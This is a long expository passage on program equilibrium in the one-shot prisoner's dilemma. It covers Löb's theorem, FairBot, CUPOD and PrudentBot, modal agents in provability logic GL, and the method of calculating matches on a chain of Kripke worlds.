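The assumption comes in only at line 7. If we replace "provable" with "true" throughout, L becomes the kind of sentence Yudkowsky illustrates with "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and line 7 becomes "if φ is true, then φ", which needs no assumption. The argument would then prove any sentence, including "Santa Claus exists". Löb included a general version of this paradox at the end of the paper, again at the referee's suggestion, and noted that it doesn't use the word "not". With provability there is no paradox, because line 7 doesn't hold automatically.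 Someone has to show, for the particular φ, that a proof of φ would make φ true.

Löb's theorem has a shorter proof that assumes Gödel's second theorem. Suppose again that PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA has no proof of φ. But PA has a proof of φ exactly when adding ¬φ leads to a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the enlarged system is inconsistent and PA proves φ.

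### Both FairBots find their proofs

Suppose FairBot plays an identical copy of itself, and let A be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

This proof depends on the two players being the same program, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". If it worked only for copies, FairBot would be no improvement on CliqueBot. They therefore give a second proof, in which two people have written FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ separately. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves the following:

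1. (□A → B) and (□B → A). Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). If there are proofs of both A and B, then both programs cooperate.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of the joint statement provides a proof of each half.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves both A and B. FairBot₁ finds the proof of B and cooperates, and FairBot₂ finds the proof of A and does the same. This step doesn't require trusting PA, because the proofs can be written down and the programs act on finding them.

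In this match, the sentence L is equivalent to "if PA proves this sentence, then both programs cooperate". Critch and colleagues summarise the argument roughly like this. A proof of L would lead to a proof that both programs cooperate, which would make them cooperate. So if L is provable, both cooperate. That is what L states, so L is now proved, and both programs cooperate. The argument is finite because L refers to itself in a single step, whereas the naive approach leads to a regress by requiring "a proof that there is a proof that..." to be written out in full.

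Critch and colleagues admit that this isn't very satisfying, since it is hard to relate L to anything the programs do. They asked whether one could prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers directly to itself, beginning "this proof is a proof of C". (Payor's lemma, a later result, establishes cooperation without a sentence like L, for agents that follow a slightly different rule.)

*Intuitive cooperation* illustrates the argument with people. Alice and Bob each plan to ask Shady, a friend who has never been wrong, whether the other will cooperate, and to cooperate if Shady says yes. Shady reads both plans and sees that if he predicts cooperation, he will be right, so he predicts it. This explains why the prediction would be self-fulfilling, but not why Shady has to make it, since a real Shady could see all this and still keep quiet. No such choice arises with PA, because "PA proves A"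 means only that a certain kind of derivation exists, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how to construct it.

### Why they don't both defect

The statement that neither A nor B has a proof is a claim about arithmetic, and it is false. Mutual defection looked consistent because the rules would tell both programs to defect if that statement were true, and it was mistakenly treated as one that could be either true or false.

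The rule "cooperate exactly when the other cooperates" leaves both outcomes open. FairBot's conditions, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, differ only by the added boxes, but they have a single solution. *A primer on provability logic* gives the general rule that any two solutions are provably equivalent when every unknown on the right-hand side is inside a box. It also covers systems with many unknowns.

Because of the box, though, a proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other does too, which isn't true of defection. If PA proves that FairBot₁ cooperates, it can also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot₂ will find it and cooperate. But if PA proves that FairBot₁ defects, it can't conclude that FairBot₂ defects too without proving that there is no proof of FairBot₁'s cooperation. That follows only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove.

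None of this has to do with cooperation being the nicer action. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects by default, and one can just as well write a program that does the reverse. Critch and colleagues call theirs CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". Without a length limit it looks like this:

```
CUPOD(X):
    if PA proves that X(CUPOD) = D then return D
    else return C
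```

When two CUPODs play each other, the same argument shows that both defect. Here A means that the first program *defects*, and B means that the second does. Each program defects if there is a proof that the other does, so PA again proves □A → B and □B → A, and the remaining four lines of the proof are unchanged. Critch and colleagues proved that two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect when the programs' length limits are sufficiently large.

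Two players get 2 points each if their programs wait for proof of cooperation, as FairBot does, compared with 1 each if the programs wait for proof of defection, as CUPOD does. Many readers had expected the opposite. CUPOD cooperates by default and, if the proof system is sound, never defects against a program that cooperates with it. FairBot defects by default, which might seem to make agreement harder. But under Löb's theorem, the outcome depends on which action the programs take when they find a proof.

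CUPOD does even worse against FairBot, because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that CUPOD cooperates, which would require proving that there is no proof of FairBot's defection, so FairBot defects. CUPOD defects only if PA proves that FairBot defects, which would require proving that there is no proof of CUPOD's cooperation, so CUPOD cooperates. FairBot gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for the versions with length limits, but left it as an open problem.

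### How different the two programs can be

The proof for FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ uses only one fact about their source code, that each cooperates if PA proves that the other does. Extra spaces, different variable names and different programming languages make no difference, provided PA can prove from the code that the program follows this rule. Howard's CliqueBot, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, written in recursion theory, would have defected against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that FairBots written in the same two ways would cooperate. FairBots can also cooperate when their programmers choose different Gödel numberings, which would make CliqueBots defect.

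The proviso about PA matters, as a cautious version of FairBot shows. This version cooperates only if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent (as nearly everyone believes), the extra condition is always met, and in practice the program follows FairBot's rule. But PA can't prove that the condition is met, so it can't prove that the cautious program ever cooperates. An ordinary FairBot therefore defects against it, and two cautious FairBots defect against each other. For a program to get cooperation from such an opponent, its own cooperation has to be provable in the opponent's proof system.

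The two programs don't need to use the same proof system. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough to have some system S for which Löb's theorem holds, which can carry out the argument above, and whose theorems are all provable in both players' systems.

In their example, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. These axioms contradict each other, so no consistent system could include both. The second system is strange, but it is consistent if PA is, because PA can't refute the new axiom without proving its own consistency.

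Let S be PA, and let □ mean "provable in PA" as before. Any proof in PA is also a proof in each of the larger systems, and PA can prove this. So if PA proves that one FairBot cooperates, the other finds a proof in its own system and cooperates too. PA therefore proves □A → B and □B → A, and by the same five lines it proves A and B. These proofs also hold in both larger systems, so the two FairBots cooperate even though their systems contradict each other on whether PA is consistent.

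However, the FairBot that uses the false axiom can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so this opponent always defects. But this FairBot's proof system has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, so it proves that the opponent cooperates, and FairBot cooperates and gets 0 points. The guarantee that FairBot is unexploitable no longer applies because this proof system is consistent but not sound.

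## Modal agents and how to compute what they do against each other

So far each match has needed its own argument. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, while FairBot defects against CUPOD because of something PA can't prove. Testing a new agent against ten opponents would have required ten such arguments, and they are easy to get wrong. At the April 2013 workshop, the participants described a large class of agents for which a short calculation gives the outcome of any match. They called them modal agents because a formula of modal logic determines what each one does, and soon called a match between two of them "modal combat".

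### Provability logic

Modal logics add an operator such as "it is necessary that" to ordinary logic. In provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb), the operator is the box, □. A GL formula consists of letters such as p and q, ⊥ (a contradiction), ⊤ (a statement that is always true), "and", "or", "not", "if" and □. Replacing each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and reading □ as before turns the formula into a statement of arithmetic.

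GL has all the tautologies of ordinary logic as axioms, together with every formula of these two forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL also has two rules. From A and A → B one may infer B, and if GL proves A, one may infer □A.

Most of this is familiar from the proof of Löb's theorem, which used three facts about provability in PA. One is now an axiom, another is a rule, and the third, □A → □□A, follows from the system's axioms and rules. The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem written as a formula that PA can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in this form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics.

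GL is sound, meaning that if it proves a formula, PA proves every statement of arithmetic you can get by filling in the formula's letters. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if PA proves all those statements, then GL proves the formula. GL therefore captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this small language. Soundness is enough for calculating matches, but *A primer on provability logic* points out that Solovay's theorem lets you argue about PA and carry the conclusion over to GL, without having to remember GL's axioms.

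GL can't describe numbers or the inside of a program, or express "for all" or "there exists". But an algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no algorithm can do for PA. Adding "for all" would make such an algorithm impossible. Vardanyan showed in 1986 that the resulting logic doesn't even have a set of axioms that an algorithm could list.

### What makes an agent modal

Let [X(Z)] stand for the statement "X cooperates with Z". FairBot's definition then becomes

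[FairBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(FairBot)],

which PA can prove for every opponent Z. Barasz and colleagues generalise this in two ways. The right-hand side may be a more complicated formula, and it may also refer to what Z does against certain other agents.

In full, X is a modal agent of rank k if it comes with a list (possibly empty) of modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a fully modalized GL formula φ, such that PA proves the following for every Z:

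[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The opponent Z can be any agent, modal or not. In the table below, p means "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The cautious FairBot from the last section cooperates only if PA is also consistent.

| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
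| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| CUPOD | ¬□¬p | 0 |
| Cautious FairBot | □p ∧ ¬□⊥ | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

"Fully modalized" means that every letter is inside a box, so an agent may act on what PA can prove about its opponent's action, but not directly on the action. This rules out the formula p, which would describe a program that copies its opponent's move. The formulas for CooperateBot and DefectBot contain no letters, so they meet the condition trivially.

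Rank prevents a different kind of circularity, in which X's definition refers to the opponent's action against Y and Y's definition refers to the opponent's action against X. Each agent's definition can refer only to the agent itself and to agents of lower rank, so the chain of references ends after finitely many steps. PrudentBot, the subject of the next section, has rank 1 because its formula depends on the opponent's action against DefectBot.

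GL has a box only for provability in PA, but it can also express provability in PA+1, as PrudentBot's formula shows. PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA+1's extra axiom, ¬□⊥. "PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot" therefore becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

Rank is easy to confuse with the number of nested boxes. *Modal combat*, an article on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, defines rank both ways within two paragraphs. Under the definition by Barasz and colleagues, the agent with formula □□p has two nested boxes but rank 0, because it depends only on the opponent's action against it.

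This agent came up in an online discussion, *Is there only one FairBot?*, which began with a guess that FairBot might be the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. One commenter replied that this is true if no box contains another box, and gave □□p as a counterexample otherwise. The agent □□p cooperates with its copies and is unexploitable if PA is sound. Both it and FairBot defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can prove this for FairBot and not for □□p, so PrudentBot treats them differently.

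### Why every match has exactly one outcome

When two agents each respond to the other, there may be no pair of actions that satisfies both of their definitions, or more than one. If one program always does what its opponent does and the other always does the opposite, no pair works. If both programs copy their opponent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both work.

Both problems disappear when every p on the right side of the equation p ↔ φ(p) is inside a box. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that every such equation has a solution, a result known as the fixed-point theorem. A solution is a formula H that doesn't contain p and for which GL proves H ↔ φ(H). Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so in effect there is only one.

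Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* includes a quick way of finding H. When all the p's are inside a single outer box, replace that box and everything in it with ⊤, simplify, and put the result in place of p in the original formula. Here is what this gives for two famous sentences:

- Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Putting ⊥ in place of p gives ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.
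- Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ⊤, and □⊤ is equivalent to ⊤. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, as Löb found.

Both sentences started out as self-referential, and both turn out to be equivalent to formulas that aren't.

In a match between X and Y, each agent's formula contains the other's action. Substituting Y's formula into X's gives a single equation for [X(Y)]. For two FairBots, this is A ↔ □□A, where A stands for [X(Y)]. If the formulas also refer to lower-rank agents, one first solves the matches with those agents. Each of these matches involves an agent of lower rank than before, so the process ends. The answer is a formula with no sentence letters, such as ⊤ or □⊥.

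This calculation applies to the programs as well as to their formulas. [X(Y)] is a statement of arithmetic about two particular pieces of source code, and PA can prove that it satisfies the same equation. Barasz and colleagues show that the solution is also unique among statements of arithmetic, up to provable equivalence, so PA proves that [X(Y)] is equivalent to the calculated formula. Differences in code therefore matter no more for other modal agents than for FairBot, as long as PA can prove that each program follows its formula.

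Now put boxes on the copier and its opposite. The copier becomes FairBot, with the formula □p, and the other becomes an agent that cooperates *unless* PA proves that its opponent cooperates, with the formula ¬□p. Call it the contrary agent. Let B be "the contrary agent cooperates with FairBot". Then B ↔ ¬□□B, and the recipe above gives ¬□□⊥. This is true, since it is the statement that PA+1 is consistent. So the contrary agent cooperates, and FairBot, which can't find a proof of this in PA, defects. (*Modal combat* has the same example and reaches the same formula, but mistakenly describes it as false.)

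The fixed-point theorem also means that some agents with quite different-looking definitions are the same. Barasz and colleagues prove that letting an agent's formula refer to the agent's own action, or to what lower-rank agents would do against the opponent, produces no new agents. For example, one agent cooperates if PA proves that both players will take the same action. This looks more generous than FairBot, because two players who both defect also take the same action. If P is the agent's cooperation and Q the opponent's, the equation is P ↔ □(P ↔ Q).

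The solution is □Q, which is FairBot's formula. Substituting □Q for P turns the right-hand side into □(□Q ↔ Q), which is equivalent to □Q. If PA proves Q, it also proves □Q, and therefore □Q ↔ Q. Conversely, if PA proves □Q ↔ Q, then it proves Q by Löb's theorem. The discussion of whether there is only one FairBot started because its author kept finding formulas that looked new but turned out to be FairBot's.

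### Agents that respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that both take the same action. A modal agent takes the same action against two equivalent opponents, because its formula depends only on what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of others. Swapping one opponent for the other replaces each statement about the opponent with a provably equivalent one, which doesn't change whether the formula is true, even if the statement is inside a box.

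CliqueBot fails this test, so it isn't a modal agent. We can write CliqueBot as the arithmetic formula "n = g", where g is the formula's own Gödel number. The formula "n = g and 0 = 0" is true of exactly the same numbers, and PA can prove this, so the two agents are behaviourally equivalent. But the longer formula has a different Gödel number, so CliqueBot defects against it while cooperating with itself.

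Unlike Howard's program with the extra space, the longer version doesn't cooperate with its own copies. It still cooperates only with the original CliqueBot.

"Behaviour" here means what PA can prove about an agent, which can differ from what the agent does. An agent with the formula ¬□⊥ always cooperates, just like CooperateBot, but PA can't prove that it ever does. FairBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against this agent.

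### A chain of worlds

One could find the outcome of every match by solving equations in GL, but it is easier to use possible worlds. Logicians often study modal logics by imagining a collection of worlds, some of which are accessible from others. A formula □X is true at a world if X is true at every world accessible from it. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world whenever the worlds form a finite tree in which each world has access to every world above it on its branches.

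For formulas without letters, one doesn't need the branches. A single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough, with this rule:

> □X is true at a world if X is true at all lower-numbered worlds.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. At all higher worlds □⊥ is false, since ⊥ isn't true at world 0 or anywhere else. The same rule gives the values for longer strings of boxes:

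| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

Since □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, world 0 represents a situation in which PA proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. At world 2, PA and PA+1 are consistent but PA+2 isn't, and so on.

None of these worlds matches the real natural numbers, where (if PA is sound) every system in the tower is consistent and all the formulas in the table are false. But every formula without letters has its real truth value in all worlds far enough up the chain. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, proves that each such formula is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only "and", "or" and "not". The combination has a longest string of boxes, so the formulas it combines are all false in worlds far enough up the chain,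 as they are for the real natural numbers.

The chain also shows which proof system is needed to predict a match. If a statement is true at every world, PA proves it. If it is true from world n onwards but false at world n−1, PA+n proves it and no weaker system in the tower does.

The chain also makes uniqueness easier to see. At world 0 every box is true whatever it contains, which settles both players' actions there. Those actions determine which boxes are true at world 1, and these determine the actions at world 1. Each later world is settled the same way, so only one set of actions is possible.

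### Calculating a match

To find out what X and Y do against each other:

1. Write an equation for each player's action, using its formula.
2. If an equation mentions an action in some other match, add equations for both players in that match. Repeat this until every action has an equation. For PrudentBot against FairBot, for example, one has to add FairBot's match against DefectBot.
3. List all the boxed expressions in the equations, including any boxes inside other boxes.
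4. At world 0, make every box true and work out the actions.
5. At each later world, make a box true if its contents were true at all lower worlds, and work out the actions again.
6. Stop when all the boxes have the same values as at the world before. The actions at that point are the real ones.

A box can change its value only once, from true to false, because it becomes false when its contents are false at some lower world, and that world is also below all the later ones. So m boxes can change at most m times in total. Once every box has the same value at two neighbouring worlds, so does everything else, and no box changes after that. The calculation therefore finishes by world m + 1, and usually sooner.

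Suppose two FairBots play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, and B the statement that the second cooperates. The equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

| World | □A | □B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true |

The boxes have the same values at both worlds, so the calculation is finished and both programs cooperate. A and B are true at every world, which means that PA proves them. This agrees with the proof from Löb's theorem, but it takes two lines and no ingenuity. It also explains why the two FairBots don't both defect. Both cooperate at world 0, and this makes them cooperate at every later world.

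Against DefectBot, FairBot's equation is again A ↔ □B, but now B is ⊥.

| World | B | □B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false |

FairBot defects against DefectBot. Its cooperation is equivalent to □⊥, which is true only at world 0, so FairBot would cooperate only if PA were inconsistent. The values are constant from world 1 onward, and PA+1 is the weakest system in the tower that can prove that FairBot defects.

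When FairBot plays the contrary agent, the equations are A ↔ □B for FairBot and B ↔ ¬□A for the contrary agent.

| World | □A | □B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

Both players defect at world 1, where □A is still true. At world 2, □A becomes false, and from then on FairBot defects and the contrary agent cooperates, which matches the formula ¬□□⊥.

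An action can change and then change back, even though a box can change only once. When FairBot plays the cautious FairBot, the cautious FairBot defects at world 0, cooperates at world 1, and defects from world 2 onwards. FairBot cooperates only at world 0, so in reality both defect. Anyone who stopped at world 1 would wrongly conclude that FairBot had exploited the cautious FairBot. The same method confirms that FairBot exploits CUPOD, because FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects at every later world, while CUPOD defects at world 0 and then always cooperates.

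### The Haskell program

Bárász and Herreshoff used this theory to write a Haskell program that takes the definitions of two modal agents and calculates what each does against the other. They put the code online.

Such a program can be fast even though deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that the formulas for modal agents may be short enough for this not to matter. A more specific reason is that the hard cases need letters and branching trees of worlds, and a match between modal agents needs neither. If there are N agents in total, counting the two players and all the agents they refer to, the program has to keep track of at most N² actions, and the number of worlds is at most one or two more than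 the number of boxes.

Solving the equations explicitly can take much more work than filling in a table. Sevilla, who wrote Arbital's article on the fixed-point theorem, tried to work out how many boxes the solutions could contain in general, and a naive count gave formulas that grew extremely fast. Sevilla also wrote a version of modal combat in the Wolfram Language and described it as "hugely inefficient".

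The Haskell program helped the group find a new agent as well as check proofs they already had. Before the workshop, LaVictoire's best agent was Masquerade, which was unexploitable, cooperated with itself and defected against CooperateBot, but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. When Barasz and colleagues announced their preprint, they said they had found nothing better until they had the program. The better agent was PrudentBot, whose formula is short enough that one might expect somebody to have thought of it without a computer. But the program let them test an idea by typing in a formula, where previously they had needed a new proof for each opponent.

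The tables and the program don't give the length of any proof. A box is true if a proof of any length exists, so the calculation only covers agents with unlimited time to search. Critch and colleagues describe the result as a finite-time algorithm for games between physically impossible agents.

For a program that can actually run, the limit on proof length can decide the outcome of a match. By the method above, CUPOD defects against DefectBot at every world, because PA easily proves that DefectBot defects. But Critch and colleagues consider a CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to ten characters. No proof that short exists, so this CUPOD cooperates and gets 0 points. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

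Barasz and colleagues were confident that this gap could be closed by building a version of each of their agents with limited searches. They wrote that all their theorems would hold for these versions "with the right parameters", since logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues thought the approach highly promising but were not sure that the known results in logic were enough to produce such versions of every modal agent.

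## PrudentBot and whether to exploit unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues saw this as FairBot's main fault. They wanted an unexploitable agent that defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. These aims are hard to combine, because if an agent first checks whether it can get away with defecting, its cooperation becomes harder to prove, and FairBot may defect against it.

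### Masquerade

LaVictoire, who posted on LessWrong as orthonormal, had a partial solution in 2012. Masquerade works out how its opponent would treat two simpler programs, called masks, and then imitates the more successful one:

1. For each mask (DefectBot and a modified FairBot), search PA, then PA+1, and so on up to some limit, for a proof of what the mask and the opponent do against each other.
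2. Choose the mask that earns more. If it earns no more than 1 point, defect.
3. Otherwise, search for a proof that the opponent will take the same action against Masquerade as against the mask. If there is one, make the mask's move. If not, defect.

Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask earns 3 points, so Masquerade defects. Against another Masquerade, the FairBot mask earns 2 points and both cooperate. Because of step 3, Masquerade never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will too, so it cannot be exploited.

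The modified FairBot searches one proof system at a time for proofs of defection as well as cooperation, and acts on the first proof it finds. LaVictoire needed this change because PA can't prove that the original FairBot ever defects. Because of all this searching, the proof that Masquerade cooperates uses PA+3, even against the modified FairBot. The original FairBot searches only in PA, so it finds no proof that Masquerade cooperates, and both players defect.

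One reader suggested a much simpler design, OpportunisticBot, which searches for a short proof that its opponent cooperates and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it searches for a longer proof, and cooperates if it finds one. It therefore exploits CooperateBot, whose cooperation has a very short proof. LaVictoire replied with SlowCooperateBot, which cooperates after checking that PA+1 doesn't prove 2 + 2 = 3. SlowCooperateBot is just as easy to exploit, but its cooperation takes longer to prove, so OpportunisticBot cooperates with it. Evidently the difficulty of proving that an opponent cooperates is a poor guide to whether its cooperation depends on yours. The reader then came up with a slow FairBot that OpportunisticBot handles correctly and Masquerade doesn't.

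### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot looks at how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves that X(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 proves that X(DefectBot) = D then return C
    else return D
```

The cooperation test, in PA, is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The DefectBot test, in PA+1, is meant to detect opponents that cooperate with anyone. As a formula, PrudentBot is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where p means the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and q means it cooperates with DefectBot.

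Against CooperateBot, p and q are both ⊤. The cooperation test becomes □⊤, which is always true, and the DefectBot test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ holds.

| World | □⊥ | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
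| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false | false |

So PrudentBot defects, and PA+2 is the weakest system in the tower that can prove it.

PrudentBot's match against FairBot depends on what FairBot does against DefectBot. As shown in the last section, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects at every later world. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

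| World | FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | ¬□⊥ → FairBot defects against DefectBot | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

The statement in the third column is true at world 0 because □⊥ is true there, and at later worlds because FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes the DefectBot test at every world, which leaves only the cooperation test. The equations reduce to A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, the same as for two FairBots, so both players cooperate.

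Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other for the same reason. Against DefectBot, PrudentBot's cooperation test becomes □⊥ and its DefectBot test is always true, so PrudentBot also cooperates at world 0 and defects from then on. Each copy therefore passes the other's DefectBot test, and mutual cooperation follows by Löb's theorem.

Here are PrudentBot's results next to FairBot's, including the match with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

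| Opponent | PrudentBot plays | Opponent plays | PrudentBot's points | FairBot's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D | C | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | D | C | 3 | 3 |

### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both tests. FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, so the DefectBot test for FairBot would be □¬□⊥. FairBot would pass only if PA proved its own consistency, so FairBot would fail. A copy of this version of PrudentBot would fail for the same reason, so this version would defect against both FairBot and its own copy.

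A PrudentBot that ran both tests in PA would defect against every modal agent. All boxes are true at world 0, so a modal agent takes the same action there against every opponent. PA proves only what is true at every world, including world 0. To pass both tests, an opponent would have to cooperate with PrudentBot and defect against DefectBot at world 0, and no modal agent does both. A comment on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues gives the general rule that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with somebody, PA can't prove that it defects against anybody. Moving the DefectBot test up to PA+1 solves the problem because a statement only has to be true from world 1 onwards for PA+1 to prove it.

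PrudentBot can cooperate with more opponents if its DefectBot test uses a system stronger than PA+1. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but this can be proved only in PA+2, not in PA+1. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, but would cooperate if its DefectBot test used PA+2. LaVictoire's preferred version keeps PA for the cooperation test and uses PA+N, for some large N, for the DefectBot test. It is just as safe, because the cooperation test alone prevents exploitation.

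The choice of systems also determines whether two different PrudentBots cooperate with each other. Each one's DefectBot test has to use a system that can prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its cooperation test. A PrudentBot that uses PA for its cooperation test and PA+1 for its DefectBot test therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, since PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with both of them.

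### Why PrudentBot has to consult a third party

It seems roundabout to bring DefectBot into a match between two other programs. Barasz and colleagues found this clunky too, and asked whether a rank-0 agent, one whose formula depends only on what the opponent does against the agent itself, could do as well. They proved that it can't. If X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. (The assumption about PA holds in every case of mutual cooperation, because FairBot doesn't cooperate without such a proof.)

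Let φ(p) be X's formula, where p means that the opponent cooperates with X.

1. Against CooperateBot, p is ⊤, so X cooperates if and only if φ(⊤) is true.
2. Against FairBot, p is equivalent to □[X(FairBot)], by FairBot's definition.
3. PA proves [X(FairBot)], so it also proves □[X(FairBot)]. Against FairBot, then, p is provable and therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. Replacing a statement with a provably equivalent one doesn't affect a modal formula, so X's action against FairBot is also equivalent to φ(⊤).
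5. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

As far as X's formula is concerned, both opponents provably cooperate, and there is nothing else to tell them apart.

People have repeatedly proposed agents that this theorem rules out. In the 2026 interview with Filan, the two of them discussed a program that first checks whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected. A reader of the 2013 announcement had proposed much the same thing: cooperate if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and doesn't prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". In symbols, this is A ↔ □(A → B) ∧ ¬□(¬A → B). Including the agent's own action in the formula never produces a new kind of agent, so this one still has rank 0.

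The agent defects against CooperateBot, as intended. On the chain of worlds, two copies of it defect at world 0 and cooperate from world 1 onwards, although Oesterheld suspected that incompleteness would prevent two copies from cooperating. The problem arises when the agent (A) plays against FairBot (B).

| World | □(¬A → B) | □(A → B) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
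| 1 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | false | false | false | false |

This agent and FairBot both defect against each other. The reader who proposed the agent blamed FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everybody, and defecting against it would be the right move. This agent defects in that situation (world 0), and FairBot defects because of it. Someone replied in that discussion, on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, that a good decision theory ought to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, but admitted that this was an intuition. Another reader saw no reason to single out FairBot, since infinitely many other pairs of programs also form equilibria with mutual cooperation. So even with the theorem, PrudentBot is an improvement only for someone who already wants to cooperate with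 FairBot and not with CooperateBot.

### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

Many people like that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues suggest that these people are imagining CooperateBot as a trusting person, and that most CooperateBots would not resemble one.

Their argument starts from the fact that agents in the world aren't labelled. Things as different as viruses and governments behave as if they had goals. You can describe almost any of them as your opponent in a prisoner's dilemma if you imagine a far-fetched enough alternative to what it actually does. Most of them can't predict you, so they act the same way whatever you do, which makes each of them a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. People don't normally feel they owe an object anything for not harming them. But a program that cooperated with every CooperateBot would keep making sacrifices for things like rocks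 that hadn't fallen on it.

In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and not infect your friends. But the virus could have mutated and made you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have had a small chance of starting an outbreak. You cooperate with the virus by going out, because that spreads it, and the virus cooperates with you by not mutating. The virus almost certainly won't mutate, so it is a CooperateBot, and few people would infect their friends to repay it.

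The paper calls the example facetious and notes in a footnote that making people sicker usually gives a cold virus fewer chances to spread, so the real payoffs are different. One could also object that a virus or a rock isn't a player and that the program should leave such things out, but it would then need a way to tell players from objects. One natural way is to check whether a thing's behaviour depends on what others do, and the DefectBot test is a crude version of that check.

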